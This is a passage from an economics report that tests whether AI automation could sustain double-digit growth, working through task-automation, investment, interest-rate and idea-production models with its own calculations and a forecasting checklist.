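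*Economic Growth Under Transformative AI* interprets *A* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, if robots can replace people perfectly. The paper also argues that full automation doesn't need a sudden breakthrough in robotics, because if anyone can build a machine that does all human work at some price, rising wages will eventually make it worth buying. Similarly, in Zeira's original model, only countries with high productivity adopt labor-saving machines. In the extreme scenario, wages for non-office work are 34 percent higher by 2030 than they would be without AI, which would give firms a stronger reason to buy robots.

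Some inputs, such as land, don't increase as machines do. In one version of the paper's model, land and other natural resources receive a fixed 5 percent of income. Automation then raises the capital share from 33 to 95 percent, and steady growth equals TFP growth divided by the remaining 5 percent. With TFP growth of 1 percent, the economy grows 20 percent a year. If land's share were 10 percent, growth would be 10 percent, and at 20 percent it would be 5 percent (own calculations). According to the paper, natural resources currently receive less than 5 percent of income, but the calculation requires that share to stay low as the economy grows many times larger. This version in effect assumes a σ of 1 between land and everything else. With a lower σ, land would eventually stop growth.

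### When a few tasks always need people

Jones and Tonetti consider three long-run possibilities: machines eventually do every task, the share of tasks done by people shrinks toward zero without reaching it, or some tasks, say 5 percent, always need a person. In the last case, the automated 95 percent eventually becomes so productive that it no longer limits output. Growth then falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, about 0.5 percent a year, which is slower than growth today.

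"Eventually" could be a long time, though. At 6.65 percent a year, machines would need 37 years to reduce the work people do from 60 to 5 percent of the economy (own calculation). A few tasks that are never automated would end double-digit growth at some point, but it could still last well beyond 20 years. How fast machines take over the other tasks matters much more to the claim this report tests.

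The paper's simulations support this. They also include research, so automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation. If automation continues its historical pattern, the three cases look the same for the next 75 years, and growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's May 2026 slides, a newer version of the fast simulation reaches 13 percent.

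The fast simulation starts with growth already at 4.2 percent, or 4.7 percent in the newer version, about twice the actual rate. It describes an economy in which all machines have been improving like computers for some time. The United States is not yet on that path, which limits the simulation's use as a forecast.

Bayesian Investor considers even this simulation too slow and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The post argues that the pace of automation matters more than σ, because it expects general-purpose robots to match a typical worker by around the end of this decade.

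The formula for continuing automation partly supports this argument. At any plausible σ, double-digit growth requires automation to proceed faster than it has in the past, and a fast enough pace would produce such growth whatever the value of σ. But as long as people do essential work, 30 percent growth at a σ of 0.3 would require machines to take over about 21 percent (own calculation) of the remaining human tasks every year, which is twelve times the historical rate.

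The post's evidence for such a break is mostly AI's rapid progress on cognitive benchmarks, including the length of tasks it can complete. The post argues that this progress will carry over to physical work, which is the least certain step in its argument. Jones's slides give self-driving cars as a counterexample. They performed well in a US government competition in 2005, but more than 20 years later people still do most of the driving. AI has advanced much faster since then, so robots may not take as long. But a forecast of lasting double-digit growth requires a date for when robots will be cheap and common, which can't be estimated from benchmarks for office work.

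### A checklist for any forecast

1. **Look at the years after the boom.** Many forecasts give only a peak or a ten-year average. If AI's share of work stops rising, or the forecast ends while it is still rising, assume a level effect until the author shows otherwise.
2. **Convert the total gain into years.** Divide its natural logarithm by 0.0755 to see how long it could support 10 percent growth. A gain must be at least 2.1 times for ten years and 4.5 times for twenty.
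3. **Work out the pace of automation.** Take the share of today's human tasks that people still do at the start of the period and at the end, divide the first by the second, and divide the logarithm of the result by the number of years. A rate near 1.7 percent continues the past. Lasting 10 percent growth needs about four times as much.
4. **Find the year in which office work runs out.** If growth stays high after that, the forecast must include robots, and it should say how many and how soon.
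5. **Check σ.** If it is 1 or higher, a single round of automation can raise growth permanently, so run the calculation again at 0.5 to see whether the result survives.
6. **Follow the labor share.** If it falls close to zero, growth depends on how much the economy invests, how productive its machines are and whether land or energy becomes scarce.

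## Calculating the investment that sustained growth needs

In an economy that depends on people, investment cannot keep growth high by itself. Suppose capital earns 40 percent of income and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1. If firms double their machines but the workforce stays the same, output rises to 2^0.4 ≈ 1.32 times its old level (own calculation). The average machine now produces a third less, yet it wears out as quickly as before. As firms add machines, replacements take up a growing share of investment until they take up all of it, and growth stops unless technology improves.

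Digital workers and robots could remove this limit because firms can build more of them, and an economy that can double both its workers and its machines can double its output. The US labor force barely grows, but in *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years. They calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as a human brain, the chips in place in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world.

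### Growth from capital alone

As the previous section explained, output in an economy where machines can do everything is *A* × *K*, the yearly output of each unit of capital times the amount of capital. Each year the economy invests a fraction *s* of that output and loses a fraction *δ* of its capital, so capital changes by *s* × *A* × *K* − *δ* × *K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate when *A* is constant:

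g = s × A − δ

Nothing on the right-hand side falls as *K* rises, so growth does not fade as it does with a fixed workforce. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production raises growth dramatically even if people still do all the research. This result also holds when machines are close but imperfect substitutes for people, and when households save less because their savings earn more. The main exceptions are economies that save almost nothing and economies whose machines produce very little.

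For this to work, automation has to extend beyond office work to the making of machines, because people still build, install and repair the servers. Trammell and Korinek also consider an intermediate case in which machines make all the machines, but consumer goods and services still need people. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 1 in producing those goods and services, consumption grows at capital's share of income times the growth rate of capital. With a share of 40 percent, the number of machines would have to grow by 25 percent a year for consumption to grow by 10 percent (own calculation). If the elasticity is below 1, the need for people eventually limits consumption, however fast the number of machines grows. Korinek and Trammell report little sign so far of such a takeoff in the supply chains for robots and computer equipment.

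### The share of GDP that must go to investment

Whether people or machines do the work, capital has to grow as fast as output if the economy is not to run short of it. If the capital stock is worth *k* years of output, then:

investment as a share of GDP = k × (g + δ)

This is the growth equation above, rearranged, with *k* equal to 1/*A*. If the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output and depreciates by 5 percent a year, 2 percent growth requires investment of 3.5 × 0.07, or about 25 percent of GDP. Growth of 10 percent requires 3.5 × 0.15, or about 53 percent (own calculations).

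An economy could grow at 10 percent a year for a while on the lower investment share, but its capital stock would fall toward 1.6 times annual output (own calculation). It would then have to produce each unit of output with less than half as much capital.

Investing 53 percent of GDP leaves 47 percent for households and governments to consume, compared with 75 percent before. If the change came suddenly, consumption would fall by more than a third. Even if 10 percent growth began immediately, consumption would take about six years to catch up with the no-AI path (own calculation). One country could reduce the fall by borrowing abroad, but rich countries could not all do so at the same time.

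Would people save that much? In the standard model of saving, which Trammell and Korinek also use, households choose how fast their consumption grows:

growth of consumption = (return on capital − impatience) ÷ η

Impatience is the rate at which households discount the future, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to them as they get richer. With impatience of 2 percent and an *η* of 2, households earning today's return of about 6.5 percent would choose growth of 2.25 percent, close to the actual rate. If machines did all the work and the capital stock stayed at 3.5 years of output, each dollar of capital would produce 29 cents of output a year, a return of almost 24 percent after depreciation. The same households would then choose growth of nearly 11 percent and invest 55 percent of GDP (own calculations).

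The investment that double-digit growth requires is plausible in a fully automated economy, where capital receives all the income, but much less plausible when only office work is automated. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, the return on capital rises to between 8 and 9 percent. At that return, these households would choose growth of just over 3 percent (own calculation). The much faster growth in that scenario comes from the spread of automation, and saving alone would not sustain it.

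### Better machines and short-lived chips

More productive capital lowers the required investment in proportion, because each unit of output then needs less of it.

| Capital stock, in years of output | 2% growth | 10% growth | 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.75 | 61% | 131% | 219% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 53% | 88% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 38% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 23% | 38% |

*Own calculation. Investment as a share of GDP, with 5 percent depreciation.*

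The top row shows the case where machines can do all work but have only just become as cheap as workers. Capital earns 40 percent of GDP today, so if the capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, each dollar of capital earns about 11 cents a year before depreciation. A robot that only just pays for itself earns the same 11 cents. In an economy run entirely by such robots, the capital stock would be worth 8.75 years of output, and 10 percent growth would require investing more than all of GDP. Robots would have to become 2.5 times as productive for the capital stock to return to 3.5 years of output (own calculations). Full automation therefore doesn't bring fast growth as soon as it becomes affordable, and forecasts that start from today's ratio of output to capital leave out this stage.

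Chips raise the required investment because they don't last long. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value a year, compared with 7 percent for other capital. If a quarter of the capital stock depreciated at 25 percent and the rest at 5 percent, the average would be 10 percent. With a capital stock worth 3.5 years of output, 10 percent growth would then require investing 70 percent of GDP, compared with 53 percent if all capital depreciated at 5 percent (own calculation).

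The 25 percent rate corresponds to a useful life of four years, but firms may use their chips for longer. Google's parent company, Alphabet, depreciates servers and networking equipment over six years and data centers over seven to 40. Chips lose value partly because newer ones are better, so a replacement usually does more than the chip it replaces. If this improvement reduced the capital stock the economy needs from 3.5 to 2.6 years of output, it would cancel the extra investment required by faster depreciation (own calculation).

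### China's decades near 10 percent

China comes closest to a precedent. Its economy grew by nearly 10 percent a year from 1978 to 2010, and GDP per person rose tenfold between 1990 and 2020, according to figures from Wachter and Wachter. Investment was more than a third of GDP for most of the period and over 45 percent by around 2010. With 5 percent depreciation, an investment share of 45 percent supports 10 percent growth if the capital stock is worth three years of output (own calculation). A large country can therefore invest roughly as much as the formula requires, at least if its government steers savings into construction and industry.

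But investment was only part of the reason for China's growth. About 70 percent of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, and only about a quarter were by 2020. If a worker outside farming produced five times as much as a farmer, this shift alone would have raised output per worker by about 80 percent, or 1.4 percent a year over 42 years (own calculation). The United States can't repeat this one-time gain, because fewer than 2 percent of its workers are in farming. Moving office workers into other jobs after automation would be a similar one-time shift.

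China could also import machines and production methods that richer countries had already developed. A Chinese steelmaker could buy a modern furnace without waiting for anyone to invent it. Rich countries already use the best existing technology, so AI would have to supply improvements like those China could copy.

Without these advantages, China's growth had slowed to about 6 percent by 2019, although the country was still investing more than 40 percent of its GDP. It had many more machines by then, but hardly any more workers to use them. If output had been proportional to capital, as in the fully automated economy, investment that high would have kept growth much closer to its earlier rate.

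### The GATE model

The research group Epoch AI built a model in which AI steadily removes the shortage of workers. *GATE* (2025) describes it in three parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", the amount of computing power adjusted for better algorithms.
2. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people do, and adds more digital workers to each of them.
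3. The additional work raises output, and the economy reinvests some of it in AI.

In GATE, an imaginary planner chooses how much to invest to maximize the value of people's consumption over time. Building faster costs more, which limits how quickly the planner can expand. For ordinary capital, the extra cost as a share of the spending is half of an adjustment time multiplied by the rate at which investment adds to the stock. If that time were two years, the investment needed for 10 percent growth would rise from 53 to about 60 percent of GDP (own calculation).

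Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world growth in the model can exceed 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires automating roughly 50 to 70 percent of tasks. These results surprised the model's developers. The main driver is the digital workforce, which grows through more chips, better chips and better algorithms at once. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6 by default, so tasks that AI has not automated still limit output in the model.

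Growth of 20 percent could not last if automation stopped at 30 percent of tasks. Even with an unlimited number of digital workers on those tasks, and with people and capital free to adjust, output would rise to only about 2.5 times its starting level. That would support 20 percent growth for about five years (own calculation). In GATE, fast growth continues because automation keeps expanding until it covers 100 percent of tasks. The model doesn't distinguish office work from physical work, so it is of little use for predicting growth in an economy that automates only office work.

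The model's growth also depends on enormous investment. In the default simulation, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 percent of world output. The five largest American technology firms spent $381 billion that year on capital of all kinds. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for the gap, such as AI firms capturing only part of the value they create, but can't identify the main one. They conclude that the world may be investing too little. It seems at least as likely that investors see obstacles the model leaves out.

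GATE's developers consider its default forecast of 23 percent growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They added three optional restrictions, in which AI developers undervalue research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers never move to other tasks. With all three, growth is still 12 percent when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks. But GATE leaves out robotics, the slow spread of new technology through firms, shortages of training data and competition between companies. It has no wages or interest rates to compare with real ones. It also leaves out faster progress in technologies other than AI, which would raise growth. Potlogea and Ho present their findings as qualitative, and argue against being nearly certain either that explosive growth is impossible or that it will happen.

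### What AI companies are investing now

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, and Fitzgerald considers a trillion dollars likely in 2027.

The companies' spending this year equals about 2.3 percent of US GDP. Raising investment from 25 to 53 percent of GDP would take an additional 28 percent of GDP, or about $9 trillion a year, which is twelve times what the companies are spending (own calculations). This comparison overstates how much the companies contribute, because some of their spending goes to other countries and to things like warehouses, and much of the hardware they install in the United States is imported.

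If the four companies' spending kept doubling every year, it would close this gap by about 2030 (own calculation). But they are finding it harder to pay for it out of their own income. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell by 70 percent in a year to $62 billion, and in the third quarter it was negative for all but Microsoft. Physical supply also limits spending. Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

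Wachter and Wachter ask what the companies must believe for this spending to make sense. The five largest, which include Oracle, invested $155 billion in 2022. At 25 percent depreciation, that would maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the paper expects them to invest $2,452 billion. If they earn just their required return on it, the productivity of AI capital must have jumped by a factor of:

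(2,452 ÷ 620 + 1 − 0.25) ÷ (1 + 3 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7

The AI sector produced only about 3 percent of GDP before this jump, so the jump adds just 5 percent to GDP by 2030. In the paper's scenario, another jump of the same size has a probability of one half in each of 2029 and 2030. One further jump brings the total gain to 20 percent, and two bring it to 58 percent.

The paper puts AI's contribution in the last case, the "singularity scenario", at 8.3 percentage points a year, apparently by dividing a total gain of 58 percent by seven years. With compounding, that gain is 6.8 percent a year. Even with 2 percent growth from other sources, the economy would grow by only about 9 percent a year (own calculation).

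The paper also projects long-run growth of about 7 percent a year once AI dominates the economy. The authors get this figure by taking 8 percent as the real return that investors require on shares and subtracting a dividend yield of 1 percent. American companies also return a great deal of cash to shareholders by buying back their own shares. If including buybacks doubled the yield, the implied growth rate would fall by about one percentage point (own calculation).

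All of these estimates assume that the companies are right about AI. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, or a race in which companies build for market shares that they can't all win. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* considers the 5 percent gain the most useful for decisions and treats the larger ones as unlikely extremes. That seems right, because the companies' spending is evidence only for the first jump, and Wachter and Wachter chose the probability of the next two to represent maximum uncertainty.

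The scenarios also differ in how much power they need. At the paper's assumed cost of $12.5 billion per gigawatt, the AI capital installed after 2030 would draw 141 gigawatts with no further jump and 1,020 gigawatts with two. The think tank RAND forecasts that all the world's data centers will need 235 gigawatts in 2030. The four companies' entire spending for 2026 would buy about 58 gigawatts at $12.5 billion each, or 18 gigawatts at another estimate of $40 billion each (own calculation).

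### Interest rates as evidence

Investors who expected 10 percent growth should already be demanding higher interest rates. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more. Rearranging the saving rule above gives:

real interest rate = impatience + η × growth of consumption

If growth rises from 2 to 10 percent, the real rate rises by 8 percentage points with an *η* of 1, or by 16 points with an *η* of 2 (own calculation). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) point out in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that fear of human extinction should also raise the real rate, since people who doubt they will survive have little reason to save. A high rate could therefore reflect expectations of either rapid growth or extinction. In an earlier post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they argued that low rates showed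 markets "decisively rejecting" the arrival of transformative AI within ten years.

Real interest rates are still modest. In May 2026, a 30-year inflation-protected US government bond yielded 2.7 percent a year. If investors were certain that one of the next three decades would bring 10 percent growth, the yield should be 2.5 to 5 percentage points higher than without AI. If they gave such a decade a 20 percent chance, the yield would be only 0.4 to 0.6 points higher (own calculation), which is hard to detect among the other things that move bond yields. Today's rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't consider a decade of double-digit growth nearly certain, but not that they have ruled it out.

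*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examined US government bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, which the simple theory does not predict. The drop exceeded 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and yields stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

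In the simplest model, this would mean that each release made investors expect slower growth in consumption or a lower chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi also list other explanations, including that AI may shift income to wealthy people who save more of it, or reduce the risk that the government will struggle to repay its debt. They can't tell from their data which explanation is right. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, finds that yields moved in the opposite direction after the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The combined effect of all releases may therefore be smaller.

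Interest rates might stay low even during a boom. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the rate on safe assets falls to near zero. People in the model differ in what they own and earn, so growth in total output need not make everyone expect to be richer. The extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe assets also rises, from 6 to over 20 percent. Companies would then find it expensive to raise money by selling shares, despite the low rate on government bonds. The investment that 10 percent growth requires depends on the return investors demand on risky projects such as data centers and robot factories, which could be high regardless of the yield on safe bonds.

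## Judging whether automated research keeps growth going

Adding more of today's machines cannot keep growth at 10 percent a year as long as people do some of the essential work. Inventing better machines and methods might, and much of that inventing is white-collar work. If AI sped up research year after year, automating white-collar work could raise the growth rate as well as the level of GDP.

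### From research to growth

Unlike most other goods, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. Once scientists have designed a vaccine, for example, every suitable factory can make it. Jones (2025) concludes that income per person depends on the total number of ideas, which depends on how many people have searched for them over the years. In this account, living standards grow because the number of people finding ideas grows.

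Korinek and colleagues describe the search with a standard equation, the idea production function:

growth rate of ideas = ν × R^λ ÷ A^(1−φ)

Here *A* is the stock of ideas, measured by how much it raises the productivity of labor. *R* is research input, which includes researchers, equipment and computing, and *ν* is a constant. The exponent *λ* is at most 1, and lower values mean researchers duplicate more of each other's work. Because *φ* is less than 1, a larger stock of ideas makes each further percentage gain harder to find.

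If research input stays constant, growth slows toward zero. Steady growth requires research input to grow at (1−φ)/λ times the growth rate of ideas. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth because research inside the economy produces the ideas, but the long-run growth rate depends on something the model takes as given, usually population growth.

Research productivity in the United States falls by half every 13 years, according to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), as quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth*. The country therefore has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

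Korinek and colleagues base their value for (1−φ)/λ, 2.86, on the same study. On the no-AI path, output per worker grows at 1.67 percent a year, which requires research input to grow by about 4.8 percent a year. At that rate, research input doubles roughly every 15 years (own calculation), which is close to Bloom and colleagues' figure.

### Why a single jump in research fades

In the extreme scenario for 2030, GDP is 32 percent above the no-AI path. Research gets the same share of GDP with and without AI, so research input is also 32 percent higher, or 0.28 in logarithms. If it stays 32 percent above its no-AI path from then on, and *λ* equals 1, the value Jones and Tonetti use, ideas at first accumulate 32 percent faster, and their growth rate rises from 1.67 to 2.2 percent a year (own calculation).

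But as the stock of ideas pulls ahead of the no-AI path, new ones become harder to find than they would have been. Growth returns to its old rate once this cancels the effect of the extra research:

long-run rise in ideas = 1.32^(1/2.86) ≈ 1.10

A permanent 32 percent increase in research input therefore makes the stock of ideas 10 percent larger eventually, which is another level effect. Half of that gain takes about 13 years to arrive (own calculation), so it adds little to the scenario by 2030.

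If that scenario is extended so that AI takes over all white-collar work, GDP ends up at 2.35 times what it would be without AI. If research input rose by the same factor, the stock of ideas would eventually be 35 percent larger. That could support four more years of 10 percent growth, but the gain would be spread over decades (own calculation).

The growth boost from a much larger one-time jump in research input also fades. For ideas alone to produce GDP growth of 10 percent, research input would first have to jump to 5.6 times its no-AI level. If it then stayed at that multiple, growth would fall to about 5 percent after five years and below 4 percent after ten. To hold growth at 10 percent, research input would have to keep rising relative to its no-AI level, reaching 48 times that level after ten years and about 420 times after twenty. After the first jump, research input would therefore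 have to grow 30 percent a year (own calculations).

AI might provide that many researchers. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the world's AI computing capacity has doubled every seven months since 2022. Since 2012, better algorithms have also cut the computing needed to train a model to a given level by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends increase effective computing capacity roughly tenfold each year (own calculation). Even a small part of that increase would be enough if AI could do a researcher's whole job, but the part of research that AI can't do is a harder problem.

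### When growth keeps accelerating

AI research is a special case because the AI it produces can do more AI research. Suppose AI does all research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, and 1 percent more research input eventually makes the software *r* percent more efficient. Doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much research. If *r* is 1.3, each doubling takes about 15 percent less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take only about seven times as long as the first. If *r* is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the one before, and progress slows (own calculations, with *λ* equal to 1).

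Economists call the first outcome a singularity because the equation reaches infinity at a finite date. No real economy can do that, so growth would speed up until it reached some limit that the equation leaves out.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, research in one field makes research in others more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips run more AI. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and part of the increase goes to research and more AI. Growth keeps accelerating if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

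A simplified version shows how the condition works. Let AI do a share *f* of the tasks in every field, and let σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equal 1. If the AI workforce grows by 1 percent, research input in each field and output each rise by *f* percent. How much this adds to the AI workforce in the next round depends on four returns:

- **Hardware, 5.** Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on computer chips grew by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent. So 1 percent more research brought roughly 5 percent more transistors.
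- **Software, 1.3.** Estimates of this return are uncertain. The value here is the one that makes the simplified version match the result in the paper.
- **Other ideas, 0.35.** This is 1 divided by 2.86. More ideas raise output, which pays for more chips.
- **Output itself, 1.** AI also produces goods and services directly, and the economy reinvests part of them.

Each round is larger than the last if:

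f × (5 + 1.3 + 0.35 + 1) > 1, or f > 13 percent (own calculation)

Davidson and colleagues also put the threshold at 13 percent of tasks when AI automates all sectors equally. Their full condition includes the labor share, which drops out here because capital keeps pace with output. Hardware research has the largest return, so automating a task there does several times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating a task in ordinary goods production.

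Near the threshold, small increases in automation have large effects on growth. According to Davidson and colleagues, automating 8 percent of tasks would double the economy's steady growth rate, and automating another 5 percent would make growth explosive. However, an economy just past the threshold could take many decades to reach very high growth.

In their best-known result, a simulation based on trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. This scenario starts well above the threshold of 1. In the simplified version, software alone contributes 1.3 and everything else adds 0.05 × 6.35, for a total of 1.6. With the same 5 percent elsewhere, the total would stay above 1 as long as the return on software research was at least 0.68 (own calculations). If AI did only 5 percent of the tasks everywhere,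 including software research, the total would be 0.4, well below the threshold.

### Jones and Tonetti's slow acceleration

Jones and Tonetti also let AI automate research. In their model, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, yet growth in their simulations accelerates much more slowly.

They summarize the strength of the whole loop in a single number, Φ. It can be estimated from the rate at which people improve at their tasks, the rate of automation *x* and the growth rate of GDP:

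Φ ≈ (improvement of people + x ÷ (1−σ)) ÷ GDP growth

If Φ is above 1, growth eventually explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ × n ÷ (1−Φ), where *n* is population growth.

For American business since 1950, the full model gives a Φ of 0.95. With population growth of 1 percent, long-run growth is then 0.95 × 1 ÷ 0.05, or 19 percent a year. Growth is this high even though the scenario assumes that AI only continues past patterns, but the figure is too sensitive to the model's inputs to be read as a forecast. A Φ of 0.90 would give 9 percent. If the rate of automation were half of ChatGPT's estimate for the paper, Φ would be about 0.6 and long-run growth 1.3 percent. With a σ of 0.5 instead of 0.3, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would eventually explode (own calculations).

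Growth during the transition matters more than the rate the economy eventually reaches, because the transition takes so long. If AI continues past patterns, growth is still only 2.5 percent in 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The newer simulations in Jones's May 2026 slides give growth rates only about a tenth of a percentage point higher.

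In the fast case, where all machines improve as quickly as computers have, Φ is about 2. In the May slides, growth is 7.3 percent in 2030 and reaches 13 percent by 2040. The 2040 date comes from Bayesian Investor's account of Jones's work. By then, income per person is about 3.2 times what it would have been on its old trend. In this case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

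In this case Jones and Tonetti also get double-digit growth, from a loop much like Davidson and colleagues'. But even with a Φ of 2, the explosion takes about 40 years, because the economy has to automate its weak links one after another.

### What separates the two papers

| | Davidson and colleagues | Jones and Tonetti |
|---|---|---|
| σ between tasks | 1 in the main results | 0.3 |
| Ideas | Separate research in software, hardware and other fields | One stock of ideas for the whole economy |
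| Start of automation | Chosen for each simulation, up to all of software research | Gradual, as machines become cheaper than workers |
| Basis for the numbers | Recent AI progress and past returns to research | US business since 1950, or the computer industry since 1987 |
| Time to infinite output | Six years | About 40 years in the fast case |

The value of σ makes the largest difference. In the six-year simulation, AI does only 5 percent of tasks outside software research. With a σ of 1, an unlimited supply of AI workers for those tasks would make output infinite. With a σ of 0.5, the same supply would raise output by 11 percent once workers had moved and capital had adjusted. It would also raise research input outside software by 11 percent, which would eventually add about 4 percent to the stock of ideas. GDP would end up about 15 percent higher (own calculation), even with infinitely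 good software.

Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks are important to the economics of AI, and describe the six-year result as an illustrative calculation that leaves them out. They also show that growth can still explode when tasks are hard to substitute, if AI takes over new tasks fast enough.

That condition is demanding, but Jones and Tonetti's history can't rule it out. Their fast case assumes that machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. The training efficiency of AI software has been growing far faster, tripling each year, though the two rates aren't directly comparable because tripling training efficiency doesn't make a model three times as useful. Still, it is doubtful that the computer industry's rate of improvement is an upper limit for technology that can write its own software.

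Growth is also slower in Jones and Tonetti's model because it has a single stock of ideas. Doubling research input eventually raises that stock by about 26 percent (own calculation), whether the research is on chips or on roofing. Davidson and colleagues' model lets the economy benefit from the fields where research is most productive. This seems more realistic, since AI companies direct their research at chips and algorithms. But the advantage matters less once AI has become cheap and the remaining work limits output.

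A forecaster could therefore accept both papers. AI research might accelerate dramatically within a few years while GDP grew only modestly faster, because most of the economy would still depend on tasks that AI had not automated. Lasting double-digit growth would require better AI to lead quickly to the automation of other research, and then of physical work.

### Bottlenecks within research

Ben Jones applied the weak-links argument to research in a 2025 paper. According to Jones and Tonetti, he looks at the share of research costs that AI can take over and suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when it automates research and development.

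This can be estimated with the formulas used earlier for the whole economy. Suppose AI did half of all research tasks, measured by cost, for free and in unlimited quantities, and researchers moved to the other half. Research input would rise to 2.7 times its old level if σ is 0.3, or 4 times if σ is 0.5. The stock of ideas would eventually be 41 percent larger in the first case and 62 percent larger in the second. That is enough for about five or six years of 10 percent growth, though the gain would again take decades (own calculations).

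The same method shows how much of research AI would have to take over for ideas alone to keep GDP growing at 10 percent.

| | Research input, relative to no-AI path | Most that people could still do, σ = 0.3 | Most that people could still do, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5.6 times | 30% of research tasks | 42% |
| After 10 years | 48 times | 7% | 14% |
| After 20 years | 420 times | 1.5% | 5% |

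*Own calculation, with λ = 1 and an unlimited supply of AI for the tasks it can do.*

AI would have to do more than half of all research tasks at the start and between 86 and 93 percent within ten years. At a σ of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 15 percent of the remaining research tasks each year, nine times Jones and Tonetti's estimate of how fast American business has automated its tasks since 1950 (own calculation). Jones likewise argues that growth can accelerate only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

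AI probably could not reach 90 percent by doing desk work alone. A chemist might use AI to design a thousand battery materials in an afternoon, but someone still has to make the cells and charge them for months to see how they age. New drugs likewise need clinical trials. Korinek and colleagues say such physical tasks are the reason automating research adds so little to growth in their scenarios.

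Optimists can reply that AI sometimes removes the need for an experiment. AlphaFold, an AI system, predicts protein structures that used to take months of laboratory work to determine. If prediction replaced most experiments, research would need less physical work, even without robots. But scientists could train AlphaFold because laboratories had already determined many structures, and few fields have data that good. Even with such data, someone has to check the important predictions.

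The idea production function might also not hold at such extremes. Its parameters come from decades when research input grew about 5 percent a year, and the 48-fold increase in the table would come on top of that. On Epoch After Hours, a podcast from the research group Epoch AI, a speaker defended the equation as simple and reasonable for many purposes but said it could mislead in either direction. A model that adds one missing bottleneck may still leave out another, or the ways researchers would get around the one it adds.

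### Evidence from 2026

Mathematics shows what AI can do in a field that needs no laboratory. In November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the 1859 Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The next day, the community behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two months earlier, about 10,000 AI agents at OpenAI had found a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026).

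These results show that AI can do some of the hardest intellectual work in research, so forecasters can no longer assume that original thought is a weak link that will always need people. But people still made some of the important choices. In Zvi Mowshowitz's account, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude moved well ahead near the end.

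The proofs are weaker evidence about economic growth. A computer can check every step of a proof, so AI can try many approaches and easily discard the failures, but most research has no such check. A theorem about prime numbers also does little for GDP by itself, while research that raises productivity usually leads to a product that someone has to build and test.

Algorithmic progress is closer to the loop that Davidson and colleagues describe. Ho and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms now become about six times as efficient each year; the older estimate was three times. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do.

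Fast progress alone does not show that the loop can sustain itself. The return on software research, *r*, is the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research input, both in logarithms. If research input has grown as fast as AI computing capacity, about 3.3 times a year, then *r* is 0.9 with the older estimate and 1.5 with the newer one (own calculation). The threshold for a loop that runs on software alone is 1, which lies between these values. If research input has grown more slowly, both values would be higher.

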